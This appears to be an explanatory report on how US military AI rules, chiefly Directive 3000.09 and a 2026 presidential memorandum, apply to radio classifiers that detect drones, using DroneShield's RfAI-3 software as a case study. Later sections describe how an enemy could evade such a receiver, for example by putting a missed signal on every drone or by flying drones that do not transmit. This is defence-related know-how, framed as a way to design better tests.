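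## Military rules for AI and a fielded counter-drone receiver

An enemy can easily change a signal by more than a smoothing certificate typically covers, or design a new signal. Armed forces still use radio classifiers because pilots control many small drones by radio, and a receiver can detect the radio link before anyone sees the drone.

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until September 3, to update it. The department doesn't appear to have published an update by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

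### When the rules cover a radio classifier

Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, including those that use non-lethal force, but not to unarmed platforms or other equipment that isn't a weapon. Whether it covers a radio classifier therefore depends on how the classifier's labels are used.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found and identified them first. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The table applies these definitions to a receiver that detects drones.

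| What follows the label "drone" | Category | Testing rules apply? | Senior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receiver with no link to a weapon shows an alert | Not a weapon system | No | No |
| A weapon's display shows the drone, and an operator chooses to engage it | Semi-autonomous | Yes | No |
| A jammer disrupts the drone's radio link automatically | Autonomous, non-lethal | Yes | No |
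| A supervised gun fires automatically to defend a staffed base against a mass drone attack | Autonomous, supervised | Yes | No |
| A weapon hunts for drones and fires automatically, with no supervision | Autonomous | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the second and third rows is smaller than it looks. A jammer set to act against every drone of a certain model is an autonomous weapon, even though its operator might feel that a person had chosen the targets. Under the directive, choosing a type of target, such as a model of aircraft, doesn't count as a selection by the operator. The classifier selects the targets when it identifies which signals come from that model.

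The first row is the weak point because the same network, with the same errors, can fall outside the testing rules in a stand-alone receiver but come under them once someone connects the receiver to a jammer. Even a stand-alone receiver's alert can lead to an attack if its crew passes it by voice to a gun crew. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring many such receivers under the directive.

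A receiver that the directive doesn't cover is still subject to other rules. For example, the White House memorandum requires testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt.

### Requirements and principles

The directive's testing rules apply no matter how the military buys the weapon. Testers must gain "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", and they must check that its AI is robust "according to design requirements". The directive sets no pass mark like the 99 percent for coastal radar sensors. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", so each program has to decide how many are acceptable.

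The directive is stricter about software changes than the coastal sensor procedure, which had no step for retesting. After a weapon's first operational test, any further change needs appropriate testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. These two requirements are in tension, because every retraining that fixes a missed signal also makes the earlier test results less relevant.

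The rule closest to an explainability requirement is that a weapon's technology and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How far designers must go depends on the harm an error could cause. The wording requires people to be able to explain the technology, but it doesn't require the network to explain each output. A team could plausibly comply by documenting the network's design and training recordings, without learning whether the network recognizes a drone by its pattern of frequency hops or by its signal strength. The operator's display must be easy to understand and report the system's status, but it doesn't have to show the evidence for a label.

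"Traceable" is one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Under it, relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods". The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with this principle. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and the directive leaves officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. Without those requirements, evaluators have no agreed way to fail a classifier for being poorly understood, although they can fail it for missing drones.

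The department has been slow to put the principles into practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts in February. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that officials acknowledged that AI weapons and projects do not always follow the guidelines closely.

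The directive requires designs that let operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate. The clinic also criticizes a clause that lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review in urgent cases. That clause doesn't mention the testing rules, so a waiver presumably leaves them in place.

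The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human in each decision to engage. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out the error. This mistake could affect safety, because an official who expects a person to catch every error may accept a less reliable classifier.

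### Manuals, guidebooks and who checks

The more detailed documents below the directive are not all binding. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center, explains in a presentation on testing that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual with procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) contains advice for tests earlier in a system's development.

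The Department of Defense's test office acknowledges on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components. CNAS (2025), a defense research institute, adds that technical scores may not reflect how well a system performs in operations. For example, a receiver could identify 99 percent of recorded signals correctly and still fail to protect a base if its alerts came too late.

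The White House memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, with drafts due on October 3. Some may never become public, because the memorandum allows classified versions. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. That definition fits the problem of an unfamiliar enemy signal. Explainability isn't among the four aims, so an updated directive might not keep the 2023 wording on it.

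Independent oversight of testing also has gaps. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* covers another GAO report, this one on the office that oversees operational tests. That office's formal mandate does not include middle tier acquisition, one of the military's faster buying routes. The directive's testing rules still apply to an autonomous weapon bought that way, but the program's own managers may have to judge whether it has met them.

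### What RfAI-3 does

DroneShield, an Australian company, sells receivers that detect drones by their radio signals. In July 2026 it released RfAI-3, the third version of its detection software. Public information about how the software works comes from the company and from trade outlets that report its announcements, so the claims below are the company's own.

According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *DroneShield unveils RfAI-3 intelligence engine*, the first version of RfAI, from 2018, classified known drone signals in real time. RfAI-2, from 2023, added a growing collection of signals, which the company distributed to receivers already in use. RfAI-3 is meant to find drones whose signals are not in any such collection.

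Unmanned Airspace's *Droneshield releases third generation RfAI focusing on wideband detection* describes how the software first detects emissions across a wide range of frequencies, then compares a fingerprint of each one with those of drones it has observed before. If it finds a match, it classifies the emitter in detail. Otherwise, it creates a new signature and shows the emission to the operator with a confidence assessment.

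DroneShield's design is proprietary, but a simple version of the matching step shows what can go wrong. Suppose the software turns each emission into a list of numbers z and stores a similar list s(k) for every known drone k. It calculates

d = the smallest distance between z and any s(k)

If d is below a threshold t, the software labels the emission as the known drone it most closely matches. If d is above t, it reports the emission as unknown. A high threshold makes the software mistake new drones for known ones, and a low threshold makes it report known drones as unknown whenever an echo distorts their signals. No threshold helps if the numbers in z describe the wrong property. If they mostly reflected signal strength, as ORACLE's features partly did, a new drone at the right distance from the receiver would match a known one.

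Detecting an unknown emission is also much easier than recognizing that it comes from a drone. An energy detector can detect the emission, but recognizing a new drone requires evidence that distinguishes it from other new devices, such as a doorbell. DroneShield's *RfAI-3* claims that the software picks out anomalies characteristic of drones. It matters which anomalies the software uses, because an enemy could try to remove them.

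False alarms are a serious problem here because most unfamiliar emissions are harmless. A receiver in a city might pick up 1,000 of them a day, two from drones. If it flagged 95 percent of the drones and 1 percent of everything else, it would raise about 12 alerts a day, only about two of them real. DroneShield's spring 2026 update added a way to suppress "low-value signals", according to sUAS News' *DroneShield Advances Decision Advantage with Q2 2026 Software Release* (2026). This would spare operators some distractions, but they might never learn of a drone it hid.

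The same update added new drones and controllers to the receivers' library, so a trial in March would have tested different software from the version in use that summer. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. For a US buyer, a library update might count as such a modification, and someone would have to decide how much of the earlier trial to repeat.

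Sales are weak evidence about performance. DroneShield's *Material Contracts, Product Release & Trading Update* (2026) announced RfAI-3 and $23.2 million of orders for a European military, but lists the two separately. Janes reports that an earlier DroneShield system was due to go to Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. The system combines radio sensors with a jammer that makes a drone hover or descend slowly, so the testing rules could well apply to it. The Air Force liked the use of AI because it requires few extra staff, according to Janes, but having fewer staff also leaves fewer people to question a wrong label.

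A military customer may have run more revealing trials. It would have good reason to keep the results secret, because an enemy who knew which drones the receiver misses could attack with those. The customer's own engineers could still check the receiver, but nobody outside could check their work.

### Testing for a drone that nobody has recorded

DroneShield justifies the new approach by pointing out that Ukraine's defense ministry registered 413 new types of drone in the first half of 2026, more than two a day. That figure reflects how quickly designs appear, but not necessarily how quickly new signals do, because two different drones can carry the same radio. The drones counted are also ones that Ukraine approved for its own forces. Enemy signals are harder to collect, since the only source may be a drone in flight or the wreckage of one.

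Engineers can still test how a classifier handles unfamiliar drones. They remove every recording of one drone family from the training data, retrain the classifier, and check whether it flags that family, then repeat the process with other families. The sample size is the number of families tested, so 10,000 recordings of one withheld drone count as a single trial.

If a receiver flags all 20 withheld families, its true detection rate for similar families is at least about 86 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Establishing a rate of 99 percent at the same confidence would take 299 families without a miss, the same number as for radar bursts. Few laboratories could collect that many separate radio designs.

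Even a test on 299 families would assume that future drones resemble a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. An enemy who finds one signal that the receiver misses can put it on every drone, which would reduce the detection rate to zero however high the average was in testing. The coastal test doesn't have this problem because the designers of naval radars aren't trying to evade the sensors.

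A better trial would therefore include an opponent, in line with the directive's reference to adaptive adversaries. One team would operate the receiver while another changed the drones' signals after each round, knowing which flights went undetected. The trial would measure how many rounds and how much effort the second team needed to get past the receiver. It would still test only countermeasures that the second team thought of and had the equipment to build.

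A radio classifier can't detect a drone that doesn't transmit. A drone that a pilot steers through a fiber-optic cable needs no radio link, and one that navigates by itself can fly without transmitting.

### Seconds to decide

A drone flying at 30 meters a second covers 1.5 kilometers in 50 seconds. In that time an operator has to notice an alert, judge whether it is real, and perhaps get permission to act. That leaves too little time to study a heat map over IQ samples, and few operators have the training to read one.

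A short explanation in familiar terms might be more practical. The display could state that an emission hops between frequencies like a known control link, or that its direction is changing like a moving aircraft's. The operator could check the second statement against a camera or radar. This check is useful because it adds evidence from outside the classifier, while an explanation drawn only from the classifier's internal values can repeat its mistake.

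Explanations can cause over-reliance, leading people to accept wrong outputs as well as right ones. In *HIVE*'s tests with bird photographs, people using heat maps often chose the wrong class even when the network was right, which gives some reason for caution. Receiver operators have more training than those participants but much less time.

An experiment on radio alerts would need to count correct and false alerts separately. For example, operators might see 100 alerts, 70 correct and 30 false.

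| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| False alerts accepted | 12 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Right decisions in total | 74 | 75 |

These invented results would show a slight improvement in total, but operators would act against 50% more harmless emitters. An experiment that reported only the total, or only how much the operators trusted the system, would not reveal this harm.

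### Is realistic testing enough?

As with the coastal sensors, the first argument for relying on tests is that trials measure error rates, which explanations can't do. Armies also rely on abilities that nobody fully understands, such as a dog's ability to smell explosives, after enough trials. Heat maps have also misled engineers, so a convincing explanation would not make up for too little testing of a receiver.

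Delay is also risky, since a base without a receiver can't detect drones by radio. In a memo dated November 5, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo still provides for legal reviews. But if officials must record the risk of waiting and not the risk of fielding an unreliable classifier, they will feel more pressure to approve equipment than to test it.

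The opposing argument is that a trial can't include signals the enemy hasn't used yet, and engineers can't predict how a receiver will respond to them without knowing what it depends on. Suppose two classifiers each detect 98 percent of the drones in a trial. One relies on the length of the data packets in a common control link, which an enemy can change with a software update. The other relies on the wide, nearly continuous signal of a live video feed, which a pilot may need in order to aim. The second should stay effective longer, but engineers couldn't tell that from the scores.

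The first argument is largely right about known emitters, but the second is stronger for unknown ones. Engineers can record the signal of a drone already in the library at many distances and in many places, and measure the error rate directly. They can't do this for a drone they have never recorded, so they need a hypothesis about which signal feature triggers the alert, and they need to test it as Trudeau and Chowdhury tested power. They could transmit a known drone's signal with only the packet length changed, then with only the video feed removed, and see which change makes the alert disappear. Both signals are easy to generate, and the test needs no access to DroneShield's software, so a military buyer could run it on a receiver it already owns.
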